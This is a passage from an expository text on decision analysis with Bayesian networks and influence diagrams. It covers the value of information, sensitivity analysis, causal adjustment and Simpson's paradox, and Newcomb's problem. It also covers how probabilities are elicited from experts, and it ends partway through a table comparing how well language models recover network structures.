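Let d* be the best option without the information. It is still available after any result e, so the best option at that point is at least as good:

max(d) EU(d | e) ≥ EU(d* | e)

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over the results gives

Σₑ P(e) × max(d) EU(d | e) ≥ Σₑ P(e) × EU(d* | e) = EU(d*)

The value of information is therefore never negative. It is zero only if the same option is best whatever the result. Individual results can still be bad news. Learning that the site is dry lowers the wildcatter's expected profit from 20 to 0, but the site was already dry, and knowing this lets the wildcatter avoid a loss of 70.

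Philosophers know this result as Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Neth sets out its conditions in *Rational Aversion to Information*. The decision maker must have the same options and utilities before and after learning, so the theorem does not cover news that causes distress or a test that takes so long that an option expires. The choice must not affect the probabilities of the states. The person who learns must also be the one who chooses, because someone with different beliefs or preferences might use the information to make a choice the first person thinks worse.

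Finally, the decision maker must be certain that they will update by Bayes's rule, and Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. Suppose the wildcatter might misread the seismic report and drill only when it shows "no structure", the opposite of what it supports. That would lose 12.5 on average. If the chance of this mistake is above 28 percent, drilling without the test is better than taking the test for free. A decision-support program reduces this risk by doing the updating itself, provided that the user follows its advice.

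Other philosophers reject the theorem's assumptions about belief. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the plausible decision theories for them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

David Blackwell proved a related theorem about comparing two tests in the early 1950s. If one test's results are a randomly garbled version of the other's, every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with the original, whatever their prior and utilities. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the converse also holds. If neither test is a garbled version of the other, some decision makers will do better with the first and others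 with the second, so no measure of accuracy can rank the two for everyone.

### Information that cannot change the action

A test can change the probabilities a lot and still be worth nothing. In the sore-throat decision, treatment gains 8 units if the patient has the disease and loses 2 if not, so the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 0.2. Suppose a throat test is positive for 70 percent of patients with the disease and 20 percent of those without it.

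| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.4 units |

The first patient should have the treatment whatever the test shows, but a negative result changes the decision for the second. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991, put online in 2013), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton state the general rule that a test for a yes/no decision has value only if one result would put the probability above the treatment threshold and another would put it below. For this test, that happens only when the initial probability is between about 0.07 and 0.4.

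Some programs instead choose the observations that most reduce uncertainty, measured by *entropy*, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. This can be sensible when nobody knows yet what the information is for, as *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) assumes for sensor networks. But it can mislead a doctor. The throat test removes about 0.18 bits of entropy for the first patient and 0.16 for the second, so testing the first patient ranks higher even though the result is useless for that patient.

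### What a risk-averse person should pay

The risk-neutral wildcatter could subtract the test's price from its value because every dollar mattered equally. In general, the most a person should pay for information is the price that leaves them indifferent between buying it and deciding without it. For the risk-averse wildcatter with 100 thousand dollars in capital, walking away has a utility of 0.5 and drilling without a test has an expected utility of only 0.456. A free test would raise expected utility to 0.533, because drilling becomes better than walking away if the test shows a closed structure. The test is worth buying only below about 8.65 thousand dollars, so at the actual price of 10 thousand this wildcatter should neither test nor drill.

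Gains in expected utility can also mislead an organisation that compares information across departments. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of two departments with the same risk-averse utility function. The first can take an even gamble on gaining or losing $1,000, or do nothing. The second can take $1,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of gaining $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $2,000. At a moderate risk tolerance of $3,000, knowing the outcome of its gamble in advance adds 0.142 to the first department's expected utility and 0.123 to the second's. Yet the first should pay at most $459 for this knowledge, and the second at most $623. The paper proves that the gain in expected utility and the maximum price are certain to rank information the same way across decisions only if the utility function is a straight line.

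### Choosing among several tests

With twenty possible tests, there are more than a million sets to choose from, and even more plans if each result can influence the choice of the next test. Even valuing a single set is difficult, because twenty yes/no tests have over a million combinations of results and the best action may differ for each. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that computing the value of a set of observations is in general as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, even in naive Bayes models, where computing a disease's probability from known findings is easy. Choosing the best set is harder still in slightly more general networks. But they found efficient exact algorithms for chains, such as the readings of one temperature sensor over a day.

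Most programs therefore look one step ahead. This *myopic* method works as follows:

1. For each test, compute its value minus its cost, as if the decision maker would act immediately after seeing the result.
2. If no test has a positive net value, stop and act.
3. Otherwise, carry out the test with the highest net value, update the probabilities and start again.

When twenty tests are available, choosing the first takes only twenty calculations, one for each test. Pathfinder chose its questions this way, and the same method can help find a fault in a machine. But Heckerman and colleagues point out that the method is inconsistent, because it assumes that each test will be the last and then considers another.

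The myopic method, which values each test on its own, can fail when tests are useful only together. Suppose a technician has an unlabelled spare part and a machine that takes one of two sizes. The part and the machine's fitting are each equally likely to be either size, independently of each other. Installing a part that fits gains 10, and installing one that doesn't fit loses 20. Without measuring, installing the part has an expected value of −5, so the technician should not install it. Measuring only the part or only the fitting leaves the chance of a match at one half, so each measurement is worth nothing by itself. Measuring both shows whether they match and is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If each measurement costs 1, the technician should make both, for an expected gain of 3, but a technician using the myopic method would make neither.

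An ordinary medical test can also be worthless alone but have some value when paired with a second test. If the probability of disease is 0.04, one positive result on the throat test raises it to only 0.13, which is below the treatment threshold. A second independent positive result would raise it to 0.34, which is above the threshold.

Heckerman and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests by net value, then evaluates the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the program recommends the top-ranked test. For large groups, it approximates the combined effect of the results with a normal distribution instead of listing every combination. This approximation works if the tests are independent given the disease. The method can still miss a useful pair of tests that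 is not at the top of the ranking.

How much the myopic method loses in practice depends on the problem. In 1968 Gorry found that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Krause and Guestrin compared a similar one-at-a-time method with their exact method. When choosing fewer than about half of the 24 hourly temperature readings, the exact method reduced uncertainty by several percent more. When locating the ends of certain DNA regions with six questions to an expert, the exact method had a 25 percent lower classification error. Both comparisons measured uncertainty or confidence instead of a decision maker's utilities.

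### Which inputs could change the advice?

A model's probabilities and utilities are uncertain, and checking all of them carefully would take too long. *Sensitivity analysis* shows which ones are worth checking. Henrion and colleagues ask only whether a plausible change to an input would alter the recommended decision, the same test they apply to refinements to a model. An input that changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount can be badly wrong without affecting the recommendation.

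A *one-way* analysis varies one input and holds the rest fixed. The wildcatter should test if the seismic test costs less than 12.5, and drill without testing if it costs more. Drilling costs 70 in the original problem, and testing is best as long as that cost is between 63.9 and 115.8. A fall of only 9 percent would make it better to drill immediately, whereas the cost would have to rise by 65 percent before the wildcatter should give up without testing. The possibility that drilling costs less than 70 therefore needs more careful checking than the possibility that it costs more.

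A *two-way* analysis varies two inputs together. This table shows the highest price worth paying for the test at each drilling cost:

| Drilling cost | Highest price worth paying for the test |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 8.4 |
| 70 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 16.6 |
| 90 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 14.8 |
| 110 | 11.4 |

The test is worth most at a drilling cost of 90, where a wildcatter without it would be indifferent between drilling and walking away. The table also shows combined effects that one-way analyses miss. Raising the test's price to 12 or lowering the drilling cost to 68 does not change the advice on its own, but if both happen, the wildcatter should drill without testing.

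A *probabilistic* analysis assigns probability distributions to the uncertain inputs, solves the model for many values drawn from those distributions and records how often each option is best. *Hybrid Influence Diagrams Using Mixtures of Truncated Exponentials* (2012) has a version of the oil problem in which the drilling cost is normally distributed with mean 70 and standard deviation 10. With the other figures unchanged, testing is best for about 73 percent of possible costs and drilling immediately is best for the other 27 percent.

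Finding out the exact drilling cost before deciding would be worth only about 0.7 thousand dollars. When the cost is low enough to change the advice, it is usually only a little below 63.9, so the wrong choice loses little. Perfect information about the site is worth about fifty times as much. Henrion and colleagues recommend the value of perfect information as a measure of sensitivity. It usefully accounts for both how likely the advice is to be wrong and how much the error would cost.

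Small probabilities need particular care in diagnosis. Henrion and colleagues note that an error in a conditional probability can only shrink when a program reasons from causes to effects, but can grow when it reasons from effects to causes. In the earthquake example, the man put the chance of a false radio report at 0.00002, which gave a posterior of 0.91. If the true figure were 0.0002, the posterior would be 0.5.

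### Explaining a recommendation

Decision analysts have a maxim, "insight, not numbers". Henrion and colleagues explain that people are unlikely to act on an analysis they don't understand, and that they learn most from seeing why one option beats another and which assumptions matter most. A program could report that testing has an expected value of 22.5. The wildcatter would find it more helpful to know that the test has a 41 percent chance of preventing a bad investment, and that it stops being worthwhile if it costs more than 12.5 or drilling becomes 9 percent cheaper. They can then compare those thresholds with what they know about local prices.

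Several medical programs explain a diagnosis by showing how much each finding contributed to it. They use the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times more probable a finding is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Weights for independent findings can be added, so a program can list each one and show the total. In log odds, the second sore-throat patient's initial probability of 0.3 is −0.85, and the treatment threshold of 0.2 is −1.39. A positive test adds 1.25 and a negative one subtracts 0.98. The doctor can see that the initial value already favours treatment, and that a negative result would lower it to −1.83, below the threshold.

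Other programs explain their conclusions in words. QXQ, built by Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan in the 1980s, compared the most important probabilities and values to explain why one decision was better than another. Some programs translate numbers into phrases such as "unlikely" or "slight risk". Users often like these phrases, but Henrion and colleagues warn that people interpret them differently in different contexts, which can cause misunderstandings.

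## Must the arrows be causal for the advice to be right?

A Bayesian network can recommend the wrong action even when every number in it matches the records, so checking the numbers with sensitivity analysis is not enough. A network used for prediction needs only correct conditional independences, and its arrows can run in any direction that respects them. Recommending an action requires the probability of each outcome if the decision maker takes that action, which can differ from the probability in records of other people who took it.

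### Observing an action and taking it

Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, give the example of income tax. A person who can choose to pay no tax will have more money to spend, but one who learns that they will pay no tax this year may well have lost their job. A zero tax bill is evidence about income only when the person learns of it rather than chooses it.

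An *intervention* sets a variable's value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Judea Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets X to x. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happened to be x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone made X equal x in every case. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain in *The Effects of Interventions* (2016) that conditioning on x narrows attention to some cases, whereas intervening changes the system.

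### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose that half of the patients with a disease have a severe form and half a mild one. Doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. These are the recovery rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severe and mild cases, but treated patients recover less often overall. Out of 100 patients, doctors treat 40 severe cases, of whom 20 recover, and 10 mild ones, of whom 9 recover, for an overall recovery rate of 58 percent. Among the untreated, 4 of 10 severe cases and 32 of 40 mild ones recover, for an overall rate of 72 percent. The treated patients do worse because most of them were severe cases. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and the reversal is an instance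 of *Simpson's paradox*.

If doctors treated everyone, 70 percent would recover (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9). If they treated no one, 60 percent would (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8).

A network with only two nodes and an arrow from treatment to recovery reproduces the 58 and 72 percent recovery rates exactly. It is a good model for an insurer who wants to predict recovery and knows only that a patient had the treatment. But if a builder turns the treatment into a decision node and leaves the table unchanged, the optimal policy in the resulting influence diagram is to treat no one. Under that policy, ten fewer patients per 100 would recover than if everyone were treated.

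### The adjustment formula

Let z be the severity, x the treatment and y the outcome. The records follow the distribution

P(x, y, z) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes the doctors' habits. An intervention overrides those habits but changes neither the proportion of severe cases nor how each kind of patient responds to treatment. The middle factor therefore drops out, and summing over z gives the *adjustment formula*:

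P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Ordinary conditioning uses different weights:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Severe cases make up 80 percent of the treated patients and 20 percent of the untreated ones, but 50 percent of all patients. The first formula uses the 50 percent for both options, so it compares treatment and no treatment on the same mix of patients. In a randomised trial, P(z | x) equals P(z) apart from chance differences, so the two formulas agree.

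The influence diagram that gives the right advice has a chance node for severity, a decision node for treatment, and arrows from both to recovery. The utility depends on recovery and on any cost of the treatment. The diagram omits the doctors' old treatment rates, the middle factor, because a decision node has no probability table. If the doctor can see how severe a case is before choosing, the builder adds an information arc from severity to the decision. But the program that solves the diagram cannot detect whether the builder has left out a confounder.

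Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes the problem as transferring information from one *regime* to another. In one regime doctors choose the treatments, and in the others someone imposes a treatment. Records from the first regime are informative about the others only if some probabilities are the same across regimes. The example needs two such assumptions, one about the proportion of severe cases and one about the recovery rates in the table. For Dawid, a diagram's causal content consists entirely of assumptions like these, and the direction of an arrow adds nothing to it.

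### Which arrows can be reversed?

Suppose the builder keeps severity in the network but draws the arrow from treatment to severity, with a probability of severe illness of 0.8 after treatment and 0.2 without it. The joint distribution does not change, so neither do the predictions. But once treatment is a decision node, the diagram implies that treatment makes severe illness more likely, and the figures are again 58 and 72 percent.

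The reversed arrow would be correct if the variable were high blood pressure at the end of the study instead of severity. If the drug raised the probability of high blood pressure from 0.2 to 0.8 and there were no confounding, it would cause the recovery rate to fall from 72 to 58 percent, and nobody should take it. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that the same data can justify opposite actions, depending on the story behind them.

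Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives a test for distinguishing such cases. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would take the same value whichever option the decision maker chose. Severity is unresponsive to the treatment decision, but blood pressure at the end of the study is responsive.

They then define causes in terms of decisions. A set of variables causes x if the available decisions cannot change x without changing something in the set, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. When a doctor recommends a drug, for example, taking the drug is a cause of the cure with respect to that recommendation, but the patient's genotype is not, because no recommendation can alter it. The genotype could become a cause if gene therapy were also an option. *Understanding Agent Incentives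 using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) summarizes the resulting requirement that any variable a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision in the diagram.

An arrow between two chance nodes can run against the direction of causation without changing the advice. Reversing it with Bayes's rule, as Shachter's solution method does, keeps the probabilities of the outcomes given each decision the same. For example, the treatment decision is the same whether the arrow runs from severity to fever or from fever to severity. The direction would matter if the doctor could also lower the fever directly, because the diagram would then have to show whether doing so makes the illness less severe. The builder cannot reverse arrows into or out of a decision node, because they show what the decision maker knows or what the choice changes.

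Heckerman and Shachter consider an ordinary influence diagram adequate for making decisions, even though its arrows represent dependence and may not match causes. For example, choosing heads or tails affects whether someone wins a bet on a fair coin, but the probability of winning is one half either way, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Their conference paper *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) adds that a decision maker need not find a causal explanation for every dependency.

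Answering questions about what would have happened under another option requires more than this. Suppose a patient with a severe case recovers after treatment, and the family asks whether the patient would have recovered anyway. If 50 percent of such patients recover with treatment and 40 percent without it, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, because the rates do not show how many patients would recover under both options. Heckerman and Shachter therefore add variables that record how each patient would respond to each option, but the treatment recommendation does not depend on these variables.

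The decision node must also represent the action the decision maker can actually take, which may have side effects. Paying patients a small sum to take a drug probably affects their recovery only through the drug. A large sum might also pay for better care, and the diagram would then need a second path from the payment to recovery.

### Networks learned from records

A program can learn a network's arrows from data, but the data often leave their direction open. Severity, treatment and recovery all depend on one another, and six graphs without cycles link all three pairs. Every one of them fits the records perfectly, but they disagree about what treatment does:

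| Arrows in the learned graph | Number of graphs | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity → treatment → recovery | 1 | 70% | 60% |
| Treatment → severity and treatment → recovery | 2 | 58% | 72% |
| Recovery → treatment | 3 | 65% | 65% |

Knowing that recovery comes after treatment rules out the last three graphs, and knowing that severity comes before treatment rules out the middle two. This knowledge has to come from outside the table of frequencies.

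Data can sometimes show which way an arrow points. In 1990 Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*, places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. If two variables are independent until someone observes a third, a program can infer that both arrows point into the third. But an unrecorded common cause can produce the same pattern, and effects that cancel out, as in the coin bet, don't show up in the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* adds that the true probabilities have to be estimated from a finite sample. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, judged that methods for discovering causes could not yet be fully automated with high reliability.

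Once the graph is known, Pearl's *back-door criterion* shows which variables to adjust for. These variables must include nothing that the treatment affects, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Recorded variables can sometimes meet both conditions even when the confounder was not recorded. If the confounder is severity and doctors choose treatments purely from an X-ray score, adjusting for the score is enough, because severity influences their choice only through the score.

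Adjusting for everything recorded before treatment can bias the estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose patients attend a specialist clinic either because they live nearby, which also makes treatment more likely, or because they are frail, which makes recovery less likely. As in explaining away, those who attend despite living far away are more often frail, and they are also less likely to be treated. Comparing treated and untreated patients within the clinic would therefore make the treatment look better than it is, although the comparison across all patients was sound.

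### When nobody recorded the confounder

If the records omit severity and nothing else blocks the path, we cannot determine from them whether to treat. Of the 100 patients, 50 were treated, and 29 of those recovered. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 untreated patients might have recovered with treatment, so treating everyone could produce anything from 29 to 79 recoveries. Similarly, 36 of the untreated patients recovered, so treating no one could produce anything from 36 to 86. More records of the same kind would make the recovery rates of 58 and 72 percent more precise but would not narrow these ranges.

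Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose doctors judge severity correctly when they choose treatments, but the note in the file is wrong for a random 20 percent of patients. Adjusting for the note gives recovery rates of 61 percent with treatment and 69 percent without, so the diagram's advice would still be against treatment. The error in the estimated effect falls from 24 percentage points to 18. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the recorded probabilities by small amounts would not reveal this error. The builder would have to add the missing variable and ask how strongly it would need to affect both treatment and recovery to change the advice.

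### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers also disagree about which of the two probabilities to use. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an act by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by P(outcome | act). This average measures how good it would be to learn that the act was performed. *Causal decision theory* instead uses probabilities that reflect what the act would cause, such as P(outcome | do(act)).

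The standard test case is *Newcomb's problem*. A person can take a closed box, or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice the person makes, and that utility equals money. An evidential theorist computes

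EU(closed box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and takes the closed box. A causal theorist reasons that the choice cannot alter what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000q and both are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the causal theorist takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version by Brian Skyrms that averages over the factors a person cannot influence, weighting them by their probabilities before the act. The adjustment formula treats severity in the same way.

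An influence diagram normally gives the causal answer. The prediction is a chance node that the choice cannot affect, so the builder draws no arrow from the choice to it, and q stays the same for both options. The choice also has no probability table, so the program cannot treat it as a symptom of whatever led to the prediction. But an arrow into a chance node stands only for probabilistic dependence, so a builder could draw one from the choice to the prediction, enter the 90 percent and get the evidential answer. Heckerman and Shachter rule this out with a theorem that variables unresponsive to the decision are independent of it. Their proof assumes that a person learns nothing about the state of the world from their own choice, which an evidential theorist disputes in Newcomb's problem.

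Defenders of the evidential view deny that it would repeat the mistake about the treatment. The 58 percent figure comes from patients whose doctors chose according to severity. A doctor who has decided to treat everyone learns nothing about a patient's severity from that choice, so the relevant conditional probability is 70 percent. Ellery Eells extended this reply to people whose own condition influences their choice. The sickest patients may be the most inclined to take a drug, but a patient who has already noticed how ill they feel learns nothing more about their condition from choosing to take it. Critics of this *tickle defence* reply that people do not always know what influences their choices. In ordinary decision support, where the user can state the reasons for a choice, the two theories will usually agree, and bad advice is much more likely to come from an unrecorded confounder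 than from the choice between them.

Evidential theorists also point out that people who take only the closed box tend to end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational choices. Richard Jeffrey preferred the evidential theory partly because it doesn't use the concept of causation. Arif Ahmed has raised further objections to the causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these objections rest on controversial assumptions, including one about how to judge sequences of choices.

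Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute is misplaced. On their account, both sides can maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities but disagree about whether a person who decides is intervening. If the choice is an intervention, it is no longer evidence about its usual causes, and the person should take both boxes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions*, objects that a robot whose choice is fully determined by its causes still faces a decision, even though a causal model has no room for an intervention on that choice.

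Stern's *The Chances of Choices* raises another problem, which occurs when a person has evidence about something their choice will affect. Suppose a doctor had reliable advance news that a patient would recover. Withholding treatment would then suggest that the case was mild, because mild cases are the most likely to recover untreated. The choice would be evidence about severity even if it were a genuine intervention.

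## Where do the probabilities and utilities come from?

Once the builder has drawn the arrows, the diagram still needs numbers, and a realistic model can need thousands of them. In the 1990s a Dutch group began an influence diagram for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, a 1999 paper (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), reports that two oncologists spent about two years helping to draw the graph. It had one decision node and over 70 chance nodes, which needed almost 3,000 probabilities. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so the hospital had too few records to estimate them. A thorough literature search found hardly any usable figures, which left the oncologists' own judgement as the only source.

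### Asking an expert for a probability

*Elicitation* is the process of turning a person's judgement into numbers. The most influential procedure is the SRI protocol, named after the institute where influence diagrams originated. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, set out its five phases:

1. *Motivating.* The interviewer explains the purpose and looks for any reason the expert might have to shade the answers.
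2. *Structuring.* They define the uncertain quantity so precisely that nobody could later dispute its value.
3. *Conditioning.* The interviewer gets the expert to think about the evidence and warns of common biases.
4. *Encoding.* The expert's judgement becomes a number.
5. *Verifying.* The expert checks that the number matches what they believe.

The interviewer often encodes an expert's probability without asking for a number directly, for example by offering a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if a certain kind of tumour has spread to the lungs, and the other pays if a spinner lands in the red part of a wheel. The interviewer changes the size of the red part until the expert finds the bets equally attractive. If that happens when 30 percent of the wheel is red, the expert's probability of spread is 0.3.

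The protocol includes these precautions because people make predictable mistakes. They overestimate the probability of events they can easily recall, and they start from a convenient figure and adjust it too little. Many think the coin-toss sequence HTHTTHTH is more likely than HTHTHTHT because it looks more random, although the two are equally probable. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) adds that experts often ignore how common something is to begin with. A network reduces this last problem because experts estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, and the network uses Bayes's rule to infer the probability of the disease from the symptom.

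Expertise in a subject does not remove these biases. Experience, qualifications and colleagues' recommendations often fail to predict who will judge well under uncertainty, according to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*.

The full SRI protocol can take half an hour per probability, or about 1,500 hours for the oesophagus diagram. The oncologists tried three quicker methods without success. When they marked probabilities on a plain line from 0 to 1, they had little to guide them and tended to space the marks evenly for neatness. When asked for frequencies, they found it nearly impossible to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features. Bets took too long and sometimes involved situations that were unethical or hard to imagine.

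Van der Gaag and colleagues then wrote each question as a short description of a patient and printed a scale of words and numbers beside it, with "improbable" near 15 percent and "expected" near 75 percent, for example. The oncologists now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, although the interviewers needed about ten hours to prepare each session. Earlier attempts had failed for more than a year, but with this method the oncologists gave the thousand or so probabilities for the diagnostic part of the diagram in two months.

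The oncologists also found a shortcut, saying, for example, that patients with an ulcerating tumour were "10 percent worse off" than patients with another type. The interviewers took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth of invasion would be one level deeper. If the probabilities of the four depths, from shallowest to deepest, were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other type, they became 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12 for ulcerating tumours.

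The group tested this part of the diagram on 155 patients whose cancer stage was on record. The most probable of the six stages matched the record for 94 of them, or 61 percent. The records contained errors, and the probabilities were rough first guesses. The group planned to refine only the probabilities that mattered in a sensitivity analysis.

### Checking and combining experts

Contradictions are the easiest errors to find. The 1995 paper *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Drużdżel and van der Gaag, 2013) describes a method that accepts whatever an expert is willing to state, including rankings and numbers. If the statements cannot all be true, the interviewer shows the expert the conflict and asks which statement to change.

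An expert can be consistent and still overconfident. An analyst can check for overconfidence by asking questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. In Roger Cooke's *Classical Model*, experts give a median for each quantity and a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* describes a version in which experts also give a 50 percent range. If an expert answers twenty such questions, about eighteen of the 90 percent ranges should contain the true value. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow.

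The World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease used this model partly because it limits the influence of any one expert's biases (*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*). However, *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that the test questions are hard to choose and add considerably to everyone's work. The questions also do not always distinguish stronger experts from weaker ones. In *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) describe a network for bee numbers whose ten experts did about equally well, so the builders gave them equal weight.

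Other procedures rely more on discussion. In the *Delphi* method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. In the *IDEA* protocol, they make private estimates, discuss the evidence and then make new private estimates, which the analyst averages.

Keeping a panel of experts together is difficult. Hill, Joyner and colleagues recruited 16 specialists to supply the variables, arrows and probabilities for the network in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (2023). Half missed the deadline for an online task, and only seven attended the second workshop. The finished network did well on test cases of cancer, inflammatory disease and nerve compression at the base of the spine, but less well on fractures.

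Feedback helps experts correct some errors. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, three experts corrected their answers after seeing them as a graph, but another gave a narrow distribution despite reporting "a lot of uncertainty". Readers often cannot judge whether a published network has such problems, because many builders don't describe how they obtained the probabilities. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, a review, found such a description for only about half of the networks with elicited probabilities.

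### Estimating the numbers from records

The simplest way to estimate a probability from data is to take the share of recorded cases in which the event occurred. If 30 of 40 patients with a disease had a fever, the estimate of P(fever | disease) is 0.75. But each row of a conditional probability table needs its own cases. If a node has four parents, each with three states, its table has 81 rows, and even a thousand records may include no cases for some of them. A row with only three cases can easily give an estimate of 0, which no later evidence can raise.

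A builder can combine records with judgement by counting the expert's opinion as a number of extra cases. Let qᵢ be the expert's probability for state i, α the number of cases the opinion is worth, and cᵢ the number of cases in state i out of n recorded. The combined estimate is

pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + n)

Suppose a geologist thinks that half of all soaking oil sites show a closed structure, and the builder gives this opinion the weight of ten recorded sites. If four of five recorded soaking sites had a closed structure, the estimate is (5 + 4) / 15 = 0.6. If 400 of 500 did, the estimate is 405 / 510, or about 0.79, and the opinion has little effect on it.

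Many networks use different sources for different nodes. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* describes a network whose builders took some probability tables from data and others entirely from experts, such as the one for a child's susceptibility to severe illness, which nobody can record directly. For other nodes, they gave the experts' table the weight of a single case and updated it with the data. They used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which fills in missing values using the current tables, re-estimates the tables from the completed data, and repeats.

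Expert judgement remains common even where data exist. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of 69 environmental-risk networks, of which 18 relied on experts alone and 41 combined experts with data.

### Asking for fewer numbers

The noisy-OR shrinks a table by using one number per cause. Builders can also shrink a table by combining parents in stages, which they call *divorcing*. In an example from Bielza and colleagues, a total cost with five levels depends on five treatments with three options each. The full table has 3⁵ = 243 rows with four free numbers each, or 972 numbers. If the model adds the cost of one treatment at a time, with a node for each running total, it needs 216 numbers. Since a running total cannot fall, many combinations are impossible, which reduces the count to 126.

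Drury and colleagues measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They took the table for anxiety from a network based on over 200,000 Spanish health records. Its parents are depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration, and it has 24 rows with one free number each. The researchers fitted five simpler structures to it:

| Structure | Probabilities needed | Average error per row (percentage points) |
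|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Combine two parents into one yes/no node | 8 | 2.1 |
| Combine all parents into one yes/no node | 2 | 5.3 |
| Give each parent its own mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let groups of parents share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

A "mechanism" here is an intermediate node that may or may not pass on its parents' influence, as in the noisy-OR. Combining two parents in one mechanism needed fewer numbers than giving each parent its own, and the error was smaller because parents that share a mechanism can interact.

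These errors are best cases, because a computer chose each structure and its numbers to fit a known table. For the structure with only two probabilities, it could choose among over eight million ways to divide the rows. The best parent to drop was depression, which an expert without the data might well have kept. Anxiety was also uncommon in many rows, so an error of two percentage points could be large compared with the true probability.

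Interpolation is another option if every parent's states run from bad to good. In *InterBeta*, the expert describes the child's distribution when all parents are in their best states and again when all are in their worst. The program fits a beta distribution to each and fills in the other rows by interpolating between their parameters. For example, if the best row is Beta(6, 2), with mean 0.75, and the worst is Beta(2, 6), with mean 0.25, the row halfway between them is Beta(4, 4), with mean 0.5. Blomaard and colleagues compared several such methods on tables that experts had filled in completely and on simulated ones. InterBeta did best when experts also stated how much each parent mattered.

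### Language models as experts

Researchers have also put these questions to language models, which can answer thousands of them cheaply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave models the names and descriptions of a network's variables and asked for the whole graph at once. A program rejected any answer that contained a cycle or contradicted itself. The researchers then counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to get the published graph. For comparison, they gave a standard learning algorithm 100 cases of data. Since a graph with no arrows has one error for every arrow in the published graph, the second column of this table is a useful baseline:

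| Network | Arrows in published graph | Errors: OpenAI's o3 | Errors: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors: algorithm with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
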